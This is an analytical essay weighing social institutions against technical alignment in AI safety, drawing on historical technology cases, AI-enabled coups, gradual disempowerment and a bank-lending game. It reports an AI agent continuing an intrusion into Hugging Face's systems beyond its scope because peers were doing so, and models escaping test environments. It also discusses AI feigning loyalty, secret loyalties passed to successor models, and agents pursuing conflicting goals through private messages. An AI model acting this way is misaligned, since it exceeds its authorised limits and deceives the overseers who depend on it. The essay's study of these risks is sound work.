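Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended the plan by comparing it with the alternatives. He argued that a large international project would probably also have invented its own ethics, missed the same hidden problems and left a few people in a position to seize power. If the project waited for the world's consent, he argued, somebody else would build the machine first. His argument depended on his belief that superintelligence needs good ideas but little computing power. If it needs $5 billion computers, as Hibbard expected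 in 2003, governments have a much better chance of finding out who is building it.

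## Do the makers and rules of a technology decide who benefits from it?

Hibbard's case for politics rested on the claim that the people who pay for a technology, own it and write its rules decide who gains from it. Historians and sociologists have tested that claim on machines much older than AI. The evidence supports it fairly well on who gained and how soon, but less well on whether a society adopts a powerful technology at all, because a country or company that refuses one may lose to a rival that doesn't.

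A technology's makers and rules could affect who benefits from it in several ways. Funders choose which problems engineers work on. Some designs give one group power over another. Early choices become hard to reverse. Owners with a strong bargaining position can keep most of the gains.

### Who paid for the tomato harvester?

The political theorist Langdon Winner made the best-known argument of this kind in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). One of his examples was the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California began developing in the late 1940s. It saved growers about $5 to $7 a ton over hand-picking, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although the harvest grew. By the late 1970s, an estimated 32,000 jobs had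 been lost. Plant breeders also produced tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could withstand the machine.

Winner thought the work favoured large growers from the start because research, invention and corporate profit had reinforced one another for so long, not because anyone had plotted against the pickers. Lawyers for farm workers sued the university in 1979, arguing that it had spent public money to benefit a few private interests. A judge partly agreed in 1987, and an appeals court overturned the ruling two years later. By then machines had been picking the crop for almost twenty years, so neither court could have done much for the people who had lost their jobs.

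Rules made outside the laboratory also mattered. Growers had depended on Mexican labourers who came under the Bracero programme, a government guest-worker scheme that ended in 1964. By about 1970, machines picked nearly all of California's tomatoes for canning. Migration policy therefore helped determine when farmers bought the harvester. The state could also have taxed part of the savings from the machine to compensate the pickers. The university chose which machine to develop, but lawmakers still had considerable influence over who lost from it.

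### The bridges to Jones Beach

Winner's more famous example concerns Robert Moses, the official who built many of New York's roads, bridges and parks between the 1920s and the 1970s. About 200 low overpasses cross his parkways on Long Island. Winner wrote that Moses built them low to stop poor and Black New Yorkers from taking buses to his new park at Jones Beach. If Winner is right, the bridges excluded people for decades because of one man's prejudices, without anyone having to pass a law.

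Joerges (1999) rejected the story in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* He traced it to Robert Caro's biography of Moses, which relied on two interviews. One was with an engineer who had worked for Moses, and the other was with a planner who measured a bridge with a yardstick, found it was eleven feet high at the kerb, and inferred the motive. Joerges knew of no earlier source. He also found that American park authorities barred buses and trucks from nearly all parkways, so taller bridges would not have let buses through. Black New Yorkers could reach the beaches by many other routes, yet Jones Beach stayed white.

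Joerges's account undermines the bridges as an example of politics built into concrete, but the rules it describes were still political. Park officials had chosen to ban buses, and they could make exceptions. On the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, the bus companies won access after a long argument. Moses also vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach. In 1951 he wrote that the 80-cent one-way fare was driving low-income families to overcrowded Coney Island instead. The fare and the veto probably kept more people away than the bridges did. The low bridges mattered mainly because they would have made it expensive to lift the ban later.

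In the preface to the second edition of his book *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner still maintained that Moses had built segregation into roads, parks and swimming pools. He added that, whatever people think of the bridges, the story can inspire them to look for other cases. That is a weak defence, since a false story could inspire people just as well. Scholars still use the story, and Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) discuss the bridges alongside social media algorithms.

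Early cotton machines are a better example of a design that shifted power. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes two ways of spinning yarn in the 1770s. The spinning jenny was small enough for a family to use at home, while the water frame needed a factory. Cotton spinners complained to a parliamentary committee, which reported in 1780, that the jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor" and the patent machines mostly in the hands of the rich. A factory owner could decide who used the machines, for how many hours and in what conditions. Owners had this power whatever the inventors intended, so this example, unlike the one about Robert Moses, doesn't rely on anyone's memory of a conversation with him.

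Winner also made the stronger claim that some technologies need a particular political order however people design them. His example was the atomic bomb, which he thought required an authoritarian structure to control its risks (van de Poel, *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*). If advanced AI is like the bomb in this respect, the decision to build it matters more than any rules that governments add afterwards.

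### Why did British wages lag behind output?

Britain's industrial revolution is the most closely studied case of owners keeping the gains from new machines. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared output per worker with real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Workers eventually shared in the gains, but many who lived through the first decades of the factories died before then.

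Later research suggests the gap was smaller. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) found that Allen's method should have given 39% for output, and repeated the comparison with newer data.

| | Allen | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per worker, 1780–1840 | 46% | 38% |
| Growth in real wages, 1780–1840 | 12% | 21% |
| Workers' share of national income, 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
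| Workers' share of national income, 1840 | 49.0% | 59.2% |

In Crafts's figures, wages lagged behind output, yet workers' share of income did not fall. Both can be true because factory goods such as cotton cloth became much cheaper, while the things workers bought, such as food, did not fall in price as much. Employers paid out a similar share of what they earned, but the money bought less than the growth in output would suggest. Profits did rise, from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landlords. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, used payments to workers hired by the year and concluded that earlier studies had underestimated incomes during the industrial revolution. Citing 46% and 12% as settled facts about technology and workers therefore overstates the case.

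Economists also disagree about the cause of the lag. Allen explained it without mentioning votes or trade unions. New machines and growing cities needed a great deal of capital, and labour was a poor substitute for it, so the people who owned capital earned more. They saved and invested part of their profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to rise with output. Allen's model reproduced the timing of this change, which he had not built in. When he removed population growth from the model, the lag almost disappeared.

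Allen concluded that wages could not have kept pace with output, because Britain needed property owners' savings to pay for investment. This is a serious objection to blaming the lag entirely on politics. But his model assumes that investment comes from those savings. A government could in principle have taxed profits and built the houses and sewers itself, so his conclusion takes the institutions of the time for granted.

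Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on power, both in their 2024 paper and in their 2023 book, *Power and Progress*. Their argument starts with employers' demand for labour, which depends on what one more worker would add to production. A machine that takes over people's tasks can raise average output per worker while reducing what an extra worker adds, so wages may fall as the firm gets richer. Wages tend to rise if a technology creates new tasks for people, or if cheaper products lead other industries to hire. Even then, they think workers may get little unless they can bargain together or vote.

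Their main example is the handloom weavers, who wove cloth at home. When machines made yarn cheap in the late 18th century, demand for weavers rose sharply. According to Crafts, their average weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, then fell back to 75 pence by 1830 (at 240 pence to the pound). The number of weavers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, then fell to 43,000 by 1850. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law prevented workers from bargaining collectively for much of this time. In 1808 the House of Commons refused the weavers' request for a minimum wage. In the Peterloo Massacre of 1819, soldiers broke up a huge rally for political reform in Manchester.

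The weavers' good years count against a purely political explanation, because cheap yarn raised their pay even though they had no vote and no legal unions then either. The later fall in their pay is hard to explain by technology alone. Acemoglu and Johnson find that weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, when Britain still had 240,000 handloom weavers and only about 14,000 power looms. Weaving was easy to learn and thousands of people had crowded into the trade, so employers could replace anyone who asked for more. A more democratic Parliament could not have saved handloom weaving for long, but it could have set a minimum wage or paid for relief, which would have made a large difference to the weavers.

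The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, criticised *Power and Progress* for defining power as the ability to achieve one's objectives. If two people want the same loaf, whoever gets it had more power by that definition, so no outcome could count as evidence against the theory. Smith also pointed out that China and Bangladesh industrialised with descendants of the same textile machines, and that wages there rose quickly. Chinese garment workers had no independent unions, so bargaining power doesn't explain their gains. Acemoglu and Johnson could reply that export factories created vast numbers of new jobs, which their theory allows for, but then trade and technology would explain most of the wage growth.

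CEPR, a Washington research centre, made the opposite complaint, that the book neglects how the winners wrote the market's rules. Acemoglu and Johnson's own history illustrates this. Richard Arkwright became enormously rich from spinning machines, while Samuel Crompton, who invented the spinning mule, died poor. The big profits went to people who could win market share and defend their intellectual property, which exists only because governments create it.

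Both economic explanations seem partly right. Technology and population growth account for much of the lag in average wages, and political weakness helps explain why particular groups bore such heavy losses. This makes Hibbard's worry about the owners of AI reasonable, but it doesn't show that owners always keep the gains or keep them permanently.

### The Collingridge dilemma

If ownership and rules matter this much, it seems sensible to study them before a technology spreads, but Collingridge (1980) explained in *The social control of technology* why that is difficult. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, it has become part of the economy and is hard to change. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people do not know the effects early on because a young technology is still changing,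 and its effects show up only when people build it into products and use it on a large scale.

The tomato harvester followed this pattern. In 1950 the university could easily have dropped the project, but nobody knew how many farms would close. By 1980 people knew, but the small farms had already closed, and growers had bought the machines and planted the new tomatoes.

The second half of the dilemma is the better argument for early social research. If a technology gets harder to change every year, a modest study at the start may be more useful than a large one later. The first half limits what such a study can find, because researchers cannot observe effects that have not happened yet. They can ask who owns the technology, who it leaves worse off and which decisions would be hardest to undo, but they are much less able to say what rule a government should adopt twenty years later.

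Hibbard's own record fits this. His forecast that wealthy organisations would run the most powerful AI has held up, and he needed only some knowledge of money and institutions to make it. To draft regulation, however, he needed detailed knowledge of machines that did not exist. Early technical researchers had the same problem, because they were trying to make a kind of AI safe before anyone had built it.

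Collingridge wanted people to make decisions they could reverse or correct, rather than try harder to predict a technology's effects. He studied what makes mature technologies inflexible, such as competition, long lead times and scale. Van de Poel describes the two main responses since then. Some researchers try to anticipate effects and design a technology around society's values from the start. Others would delay committing society to the technology and use the time for small, careful trials. Van de Poel thinks anticipation alone is somewhat naive, partly because a new technology can change the values that people meant to build into it.

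Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student, applied the dilemma to advanced AI in a 2013 lecture. *Miles Brundage Gives Online Lecture on Artificial General Intelligence*, a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, reports that he saw a "sweet spot" in the middle of a technology's development, when people can foresee its social effects and still influence them. He therefore recommended continuous monitoring. That is good advice if AI develops gradually. In a hard takeoff, the middle period might last weeks, and the reversible trials van de Poel discusses would not help if one harmed everyone.

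Societies have often been late to build the institutions a new technology needs. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models with print, markets and bureaucracies. People tempered those with peer review, libel law, deposit insurance and financial regulators, but only after long and deliberate effort. Farrell and colleagues expect a similar struggle over AI, because a few companies own the models and may keep the benefits at other people's expense.

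They also argue that such models are not agents, but this part of the comparison is now harder to defend because companies use AI models as agents and some models have broken out of their test environments. Print and deposit banking did a lot of harm, but neither could work against the people trying to regulate it. The historical cases are therefore a better guide to political risk than to technical risk. A society can compensate displaced workers a generation late, though badly and after great suffering, but it may not get the chance to correct a loss of control over AI.

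### Does competition make the choice instead?

Some historians and philosophers have doubted that people choose their technologies. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, dates the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist. Societies with the same machines have had very different laws and politics, so the remark is easy to refute if taken literally.

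The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, put forward a more careful version in 2015. He accepted that people shape technologies in many ways when one looks closely at a particular design or place. But he argued that over longer periods and across many societies, military and economic competition limits which of those choices survive. If a state rejects a technology that strengthens armies or makes workers more productive, its rivals may conquer it, outgrow it or frighten it into adopting the technology after all. He called this mechanism military-economic adaptationism. It does not require machines to have a will of their own, or anybody to want the outcome.

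From the 1630s, for example, Japan's rulers restricted foreign contact and tightly controlled gun-making, and for two centuries no outside power forced them to change. This was a real choice, but it lasted only until they met a competitor that had chosen differently. American warships arrived in 1853, and Japan soon had to sign treaties on terms it disliked. Within about twenty years it had a new government, a conscript army, telegraph lines and a railway.

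A technology with many uses is especially hard to refuse. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue that the deepest military changes have come more from general-purpose technologies, such as steam engines, electricity and computers, than from single weapons. A government could give up one type of missile without changing the rest of its economy, but giving up electricity would have meant giving up modern factories too. Since AI is useful for almost everything, a country that wanted to do without it would face much the same problem.

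The tomato growers were in this position on a smaller scale. Once a neighbour could save $5 to $7 a ton, a farmer who kept hiring pickers out of loyalty would probably have gone out of business. Sociologists could have explained the process to him without making it easier to resist.

Competition leaves societies more choice about who benefits from a technology than about whether to adopt it. During the 20th century, Sweden and the United States adopted much the same industrial technologies but shared the resulting income very differently, and both remained rich. Governments also make many of the rules under which firms compete, such as patents, minimum wages and bans on some ways of cutting costs. The competition Dafoe describes is therefore a bigger obstacle to plans to stop AI than to plans to spread its benefits.

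Competition also threatens safety because it tends to favour developers who skip costly precautions, a problem that researchers have since modelled as a race. Institutions can require every developer to take these precautions, or engineers can make them cheap enough that developers gain little by skipping them. The history of smallpox shows how much a cheaper, simpler method can change what institutions have to do.

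### How a better vaccine helped weak institutions

Edward Jenner tested vaccination against smallpox in 1796, and by the early 1950s vaccination had eliminated the disease from Europe and North America. Yet in 1967 smallpox still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The usual liquid vaccine spoiled within days in hot countries, so vaccination campaigns there needed refrigerators, dependable electricity and quick transport to villages. Many governments could provide none of these.

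In the early 1950s Leslie Collier, at the Lister Institute in London, developed a way to freeze-dry smallpox vaccine in large quantities. Well-made dried vaccine could survive a month at 37°C, so a health worker could carry it in a bag. In the 1960s vaccinators got a two-pronged needle that used about a quarter as much vaccine and took minutes to learn. Countries could now run a campaign with few doctors and almost no cold storage.

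This favours the technical side of the dispute. Reforming dozens of health services until each could keep a liquid vaccine cold would have taken far longer than drying the vaccine. But dried vaccine did not eradicate smallpox by itself. The World Health Organization adopted the goal of eradication in 1959, after Collier had developed his method, but gave the programme little money for several years. Progress was slow until a better-funded campaign began in 1967. Its organisers learned to search for outbreaks and vaccinate the people around each case, which worked better than trying to vaccinate everyone. In India more than 100,000 health workers went from house to house looking for patients. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in October 1977.

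In Indonesia, health officials under Dutch rule used an earlier dried vaccine to eliminate smallpox by the late 1930s. The disease returned in 1947, after war and its aftermath had disrupted vaccination. The vaccine was as good as before, but the institutions that delivered it had failed and too few people were getting it.

Collier's work was so useful partly because tropical clinics often had no refrigerators. A chemist who didn't know this fact about institutions, and knew only that the vaccine worked in London, might have tried to improve something else. Similarly, a study of what AI companies can afford, and what they skip when they are in a hurry, could help technical researchers choose which safety methods to develop. That is a good reason to do some social research early, but not a reason for technical researchers to stop and wait for it.

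Smallpox was an easier problem than AI in at least two ways. It had no animal host, and most patients had a rash that anyone could learn to recognise, whereas a dangerous AI system may look harmless. Vaccination also protected the country that paid for it, and rivals gained no advantage by refusing it, but an AI developer that does extra safety work may lose customers to one that doesn't.

The Soviet Union's role in eradicating smallpox supports some of what Dafoe argued. It proposed global eradication in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, even though its main rival, the United States, would also benefit. It also developed smallpox as a weapon. According to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, this work continued long after the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. The two superpowers could cooperate on a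 vaccine because it threatened neither, but that cooperation did not end the competition in weapons. After smallpox disappeared, countries stopped vaccinating against it, which made the weapon more dangerous.

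## If AI systems did what they were told, would bad institutions still cause disaster?

Knowledge of smallpox helped doctors wipe out the disease and also helped Soviet scientists prepare it as a weapon. A method for making AI obedient could also do good or harm, depending on who used it.

Developers do not have such a method yet. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the evaluation organisation METR investigated. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann quotes one agent that noted the attack was outside its intended scope but continued anyway: "peers doing it. We should continue".

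Even if every AI system reliably did what its owner intended, owners could still use their systems against other people. Competing owners could each make a sensible choice and all end up worse off. Governments and companies might stop looking after people whose work they no longer needed.

### How could a small group use AI to seize power?

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse. In 1973 two senior American officials gave up their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check, because a leader could replace people who might refuse with machines that would always obey.

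This can start without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace its soldiers. The builders train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state. The head of state has argued for robots that obey him, and everyone else is in a hurry, so nobody settles whether the law or the head of state comes first. As a result, the robots sometimes follow illegal orders.

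AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A chief executive could tell a company's AI systems to make the next generation loyal to him, and no human engineer would need to know. That generation could do the same to its successors, until governments and armies were buying systems loyal to him.

A few people might also keep the best AI for themselves. Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company to have about 10<sup>23</sup> operations per second of computing power by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, so if each copy of an AI needed as much computing power as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies. That range is too wide to plan around, but even at the low end, one person could direct a million AI workers day and night.

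Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, sometimes with only a few battalions. But few were in mature democracies. Davidson and colleagues also do not estimate how many leaders would try. Their scenarios require AI that outperforms the best human experts at things like weapons design, hacking and political strategy. Most also require a government or army to hand over a lot of work to AI. A country that kept human soldiers would be much harder to take over.

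The LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that the danger of a coup exists whether or not anyone solves alignment. If nobody has solved it, a plotter might use AI that only pretends to be loyal and later takes power for itself. A reader of the post added that plotters would make such a takeover easier, since they would have to trust the AI and could not easily ask other people to check it.

The proposed remedies combine institutions and engineering. Companies would train their AI to refuse to help with coups, auditors would look for hidden loyalties, and governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to seize power. Inventing a reliable test for hidden loyalties still requires technical research. But auditors can only use such a test if the company gives them enough access to the model and its training data, and a company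 with something to hide won't do that unless a law or contract forces it to.

### Two banks with perfectly obedient AI

Harm can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose two banks, A and B, each let an AI system manage their lending. Each bank can tell its AI to keep a safety reserve or lend it out. If both keep their reserves, each bank earns $10 million a year. A bank that lends its reserve while its rival keeps one takes $4 million of business from the rival. But each reserve lent out adds ten percentage points to the chance of a crash that year, which would cost each bank $30 million and the public $200 million.

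Each missing reserve therefore costs each bank $3 million a year on average and costs the public $20 million. If A alone lends its reserve, it earns 10 + 4 − 3 = $11 million, and B earns 10 − 4 − 3 = $3 million. If both banks lend their reserves, neither takes business from the other, and each earns 10 − 6 = $4 million.

| Average yearly result, in millions of dollars | B keeps its reserve | B lends its reserve |
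|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its reserve** | A 10, B 10, public 0 | A 3, B 11, public −20 |
| **A lends its reserve** | A 11, B 3, public −20 | A 4, B 4, public −40 |

Whatever B does, A earns $1 million more by lending its reserve, and the same is true for B, so both lend. Each bank then earns $4 million when it could have earned $10 million, and the public loses $40 million a year on average. Both AI systems did exactly what they were told, and neither bank misjudged its own interests. The losses happen because each bank bears only $3 million of the $26 million in harm that its decision adds. If armies with similar incentives let AI decide how fast to return fire, the result would be a war instead of a crash.

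A regulator could solve this by fining a bank $2 million a year for lending its reserve. Lending would then earn a bank $9 million instead of $10 million if its rival kept its reserve, and $2 million instead of $3 million if its rival also lent, so both banks would keep their reserves. Engineers could also solve it by making a safe bank so cheap to run that it lost only $2 million of business to a reckless rival. Lending would then earn $9 million instead of $10 million, or $4 million instead of $5 million, in the same two cases. Making the AI more obedient would change none of these numbers, so the engineers would have to make caution cheaper.

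The banks might also keep their reserves without help, because they face the same choice every year. If A lends its reserve, B can do the same from the next year on, so A gains $1 million once and loses $6 million in every later year. Keeping the reserve pays as long as A values next year's profit at least one-seventh as much as this year's, and most firms would. This incentive fails if B can't see what A has done, or if one good year lets A drive B out of business for good. Both could apply to AI developers, who keep much of their work secret and may believe that a large enough lead would be permanent.

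Großmann makes the same point in general terms. He argues that alignment does not carry over from the parts to the whole, so people have to establish it again for groups of AI systems, and again when those groups deal with people and institutions. He cites a 2026 experiment in which Shen and colleagues compared single AI systems with teams of agents, using models trained to follow the same ethical principles. The teams did better on business goals but worse on ethics. He also cites an experiment in which Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and let them send private messages. The messages could lead the agents to pursue conflicting goals, and the group then did worse.

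Großmann admits that none of these experiments showed the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The experiments are evidence that current safety training doesn't reliably extend to groups. The stronger claim, that even perfect obedience wouldn't reliably make groups safe, depends on reasoning like the bank example.

His best case involves a single, much simpler program. Ensign and colleagues (2018) studied software that sends police to places with a lot of recorded crime. More police record more crime, so the software sends still more of them. This feedback can run out of control even if the police record crime accurately everywhere they go. The software does what it was told, but the people who chose its task overlooked how crime figures are produced, which a criminologist could have told them.

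### What if institutions no longer need people?

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slower route to disaster, which they called gradual disempowerment. It does not require any AI system to seek power or plot with others.

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better alternative to people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship.
2. Companies and states that replace people do better than those that don't, so competition pushes the others to follow, even if few of them like where this leads.
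3. People lose much of their influence. Employers have had to pay workers because they needed them, and states have looked after citizens partly because they needed their taxes, labour and military service.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. A company with no workers can still lobby for laws that suit it, and AI-made films and articles can persuade people that handing over more decisions is natural.
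5. Eventually people cannot reverse the change, because their wages, strikes and votes no longer have much force.

Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent for the third step. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments often become less accountable when their money comes from natural resources instead of taxpayers, and that taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. This suggests that having good institutions before the money arrives matters a great deal.

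In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) accepted that people would stop earning wages but denied that everyone would lose power. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human, and if AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it. He could not see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose control if their AI was aligned. He thought it more likely that a small number of people would end up with nearly all the power. He guessed that a future in which every human loses power despite solved alignment was about ten times less likely than either this concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

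This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose, but the main point holds because obedient AI would still have left most people powerless.

Kulveit and his co-authors answered in the comments on Davidson's post that someone can hold formal power without real control. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but he has almost no say over it. Another reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. On that reading, the history of the monarchy is a better precedent for a violent takeover than for a gradual one.

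The argument about property is a stronger reason to think bad institutions would still cause disaster. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. If everybody lives on investments, everybody depends on the state to protect their property. Davidson suggested that governments could give each person some capital and let them spend only the interest. That would spread the income widely, but a state that no longer needed its citizens could take the capital back.

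Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that these scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes things worse and none that holds them back. In them, society slides towards catastrophe with no serious opposition. But people act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail take their money out, and the bank fails. Similarly, workers who expected AI to replace them might form parties, block laws or go on strike long before it could. Jedlička thinks the biggest disruptions may come from such reactions as well as from the technology.

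This seriously weakens any forecast of a quiet decline. But strikes work because employers need the strikers. Britain's handloom weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage when employers could easily replace them, and got nothing. People who wanted to resist would probably have to do it early, while others still depended on their work. Jedlička's argument gives us more reason to expect early resistance, but it doesn't show whether that resistance would succeed.

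There might also be a technical solution. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, another LessWrong post, calls current technical plans necessary but not sufficient. A commenter replied that corrigibility would solve the problem. Corrigibility usually means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off, though the commenter meant something more demanding. Such systems would make it easier to change course, but in the bank example both banks could give their AI new instructions at any time and had no reason to.

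### Is any safety research safe whoever receives it?

If obedient AI can do this much harm, research on making AI obedient might also do harm. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had followed the debate for about 15 years, argued in 2024 that no technical advance in AI safety is safe in itself, and that whether it helps depends on the people who receive it. He gave three examples.

- **Obedience.** A user can ask an AI that follows instructions to help build a more dangerous AI, for instance by writing the code. Critch remarked that people used to think of this as science fiction and that it had become standard practice.
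- **Interpretability.** Tools for understanding the inside of a model help developers see what they are building, so they also help them build faster, which may intensify a race.
- **Truthfulness.** Someone who wants to build an unsafe system can put questions to a truthful AI and rely on the answers.

Critch added that progress on alignment almost always speeds up AI development, because companies immediately use it to make better products. He wanted researchers to continue, but to work out who would use their ideas, and for what, before assuming the ideas would help.

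One commenter replied that this depends on what alignment means. If an AI obeys its user and the user destroys the world with it, the commenter would say that alignment succeeded and things went wrong anyway. The commenter also argued that someone who thinks accidents are a much bigger danger than obedience to the wrong people can reasonably work on making AI obedient without studying who will use it, even if the work speeds up AI development.

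Research that makes AI systems more obedient could reduce or increase the total risk, depending on how much it raises the chance of tyranny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it cuts the chance of a catastrophic accident from 30% to 10% but raises the chance of a permanent tyranny from 5% to 15%. If the two are equally bad and only one of them can happen, the total risk falls from 35% to 25%, and the research is worth doing. If the chance of tyranny rises to 30% instead, the total is 40%, and the research has made things worse. Critch's examples show that the chance of tyranny can rise, but not by how much. His critic didn't know either, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

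Misuse of obedient AI and loss of control over AI may not be equally bad. Another commenter thought that almost nothing people did with AI could be worse than a superintelligent system out of control. But Davidson and colleagues warn that a group that seized power might use AI to keep it indefinitely, even after its leader died.

Other readers wondered whether researchers could aim at human flourishing instead of obedience. Critch liked the aim but said that nobody could tell whether a technique would serve it without a model of how people, businesses and governments would use the technique. A reader replied that people don't have good models like that for any technology, even in hindsight. If that is right, Critch's advice is sensible but very hard to follow.

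### Whom should an aligned AI obey?

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) examines a version of the argument in which alignment must make misuse easier because a fully aligned AI, by definition, does whatever its operators want. The paper replies that an AI is always aligned with some particular group, which could be its designers, its users or a much larger population. If the group is large enough, alignment does not by itself imply that the AI would help a few people harm the rest. Yudkowsky argued similarly in 2003 that anyone able to give an AI chosen values could give it fair ones.

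That deals with the definition, but somebody, usually the company that owns the AI, still has to choose the group. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is an attempt to choose well. It describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and the company uses it in training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, singles out a passage saying that Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

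A would-be dictator would find a model like that much less useful than an obedient one, provided the training worked. Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document. The company can also rewrite the document, or train another model without the rule. A contributor to Lawfare asks where a company gets the authority to give its product a constitution. *Pluralism in AI Governance* describes one possible answer, in which citizens' assemblies would help write the principles. Whoever writes them, something outside the company has to keep them in force when its leaders want to drop them.

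Großmann doubts that there is a single, fixed set of values to write down. People disagree about what they want, and it is hard to find out what they want or what an action will lead to. An AI might help a drug company improve a protein with everyone's approval, and then a new disease might appear that relies on a similar protein. Even a small correction involves a judgement. When Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) removed sexist associations from a language system, they cut the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Somebody had to decide that the first link was a stereotype and the second was part of the word's meaning.

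Values also change, and AI may help change them. People who talk to AI every day might come to accept it making decisions that their parents would have made themselves. An AI that followed public opinion would then be following opinions it had helped create.

Even so, some targets are feasible. Almost nobody wants AI to help overthrow an elected government, so developers can adopt a rule against that before philosophers agree about human values. Großmann accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-defined goals under restricted conditions. His argument is strongest for AI with wide responsibilities, such as allocating medical care or advising a ministry. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) propose that such systems should follow principles chosen through a fair process, so that people need not agree on the values themselves. Großmann replies that this only replaces the search for the right values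 with a search for a fair process. That may still be progress, because people have centuries of experience with voting rules, courts and constitutional conventions. Political scientists could probably help more than mathematicians with this part of alignment.

### Could aligned AI repair the institutions?

The main reply is that aligned AI would greatly help fix bad institutions. Davidson argued that leaders who had solved alignment could have honest superintelligent advisers, which would warn them of a coming disaster in time. In his view, only a few governments and companies would have to agree on what to do, they would deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them make and keep a bargain. He also thought that slow problems could wait until better AI could work on them. Others have suggested giving every citizen an AI representative to look after their interests.

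A truthful AI adviser would tell each of the two banks what is in the table, which they already know. It would do more good if it could inspect the other bank's reserve without revealing business secrets, because both banks could then catch cheating quickly. AI is likely to help most when people want to cooperate but can't check up on each other, and will help much less when one side would be better off if the other lost.

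Even checking whether an AI will keep a promise may be difficult. When Davidson tried to make the best case against his own view, he imagined that one country's AI would have to inspect the training data and code of another country's AI to check this. The other country would refuse, because it had no way to verify the inspector.

Leaders also have to listen to good advice. One of Kulveit's co-authors asked why politicians so often appoint bad advisers now, when better ones are available. Governments have had detailed scientific reports on climate change since 1990 and have still done less than the reports call for. Even when everyone accepts the advice, they may quarrel over how to divide the gains from cooperation.

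Companies might not sell truthful AI advisers if customers prefer to be flattered. Davidson considered this but was not very worried. Developers have to make AI truthful wherever people can check its answers, and he thought this truthfulness might well carry over to questions people can't check. He also expected companies' employees to want the truth.

Giving citizens AI representatives has problems both before and after AI can do most people's jobs. Before then, organisations with money and expert staff will get more out of AI than a citizen with one basic assistant, and a government might run tens of thousands of better ones. Afterwards, a citizen may get excellent advice but have nothing left to bargain with. Whoever supplies the assistants could also change whose interests they serve.

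AI could improve institutions that are already fairly good, but it can't be relied on to rescue bad ones, because the people who run those would be giving it the instructions. There is some reason for hope before anyone has a decisive lead. Davidson and colleagues point out that powerful people who don't know which of them will be able to seize control all have an interest in making sure that nobody can. They will lose that interest once one of them is clearly ahead.

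## Can institutions keep AI safe without a technical solution?

Suppose a country has honest regulators, independent courts and companies that obey the law, but nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe. The regulators could order companies to build only safe systems, but the companies would not know how to comply, and inspectors would not know what to look for.

A safety rule normally depends on knowing how companies can make their systems safe, how to test whether their method worked, and how inspectors can check that companies have complied. Anyone who wants social science to come first has to explain where this knowledge will come from.

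Yudkowsky challenged supporters of regulation on this point in 2003 and set out the argument more fully in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He sorted plans for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A local plan needs one capable group with enough money. A majoritarian plan needs most of a legislature, an electorate or the world's governments. A unanimous plan fails if even a small group refuses, and he thought such plans were unworkable. He usually preferred local plans because raising $100 million is hard but much easier than changing politics around the world.

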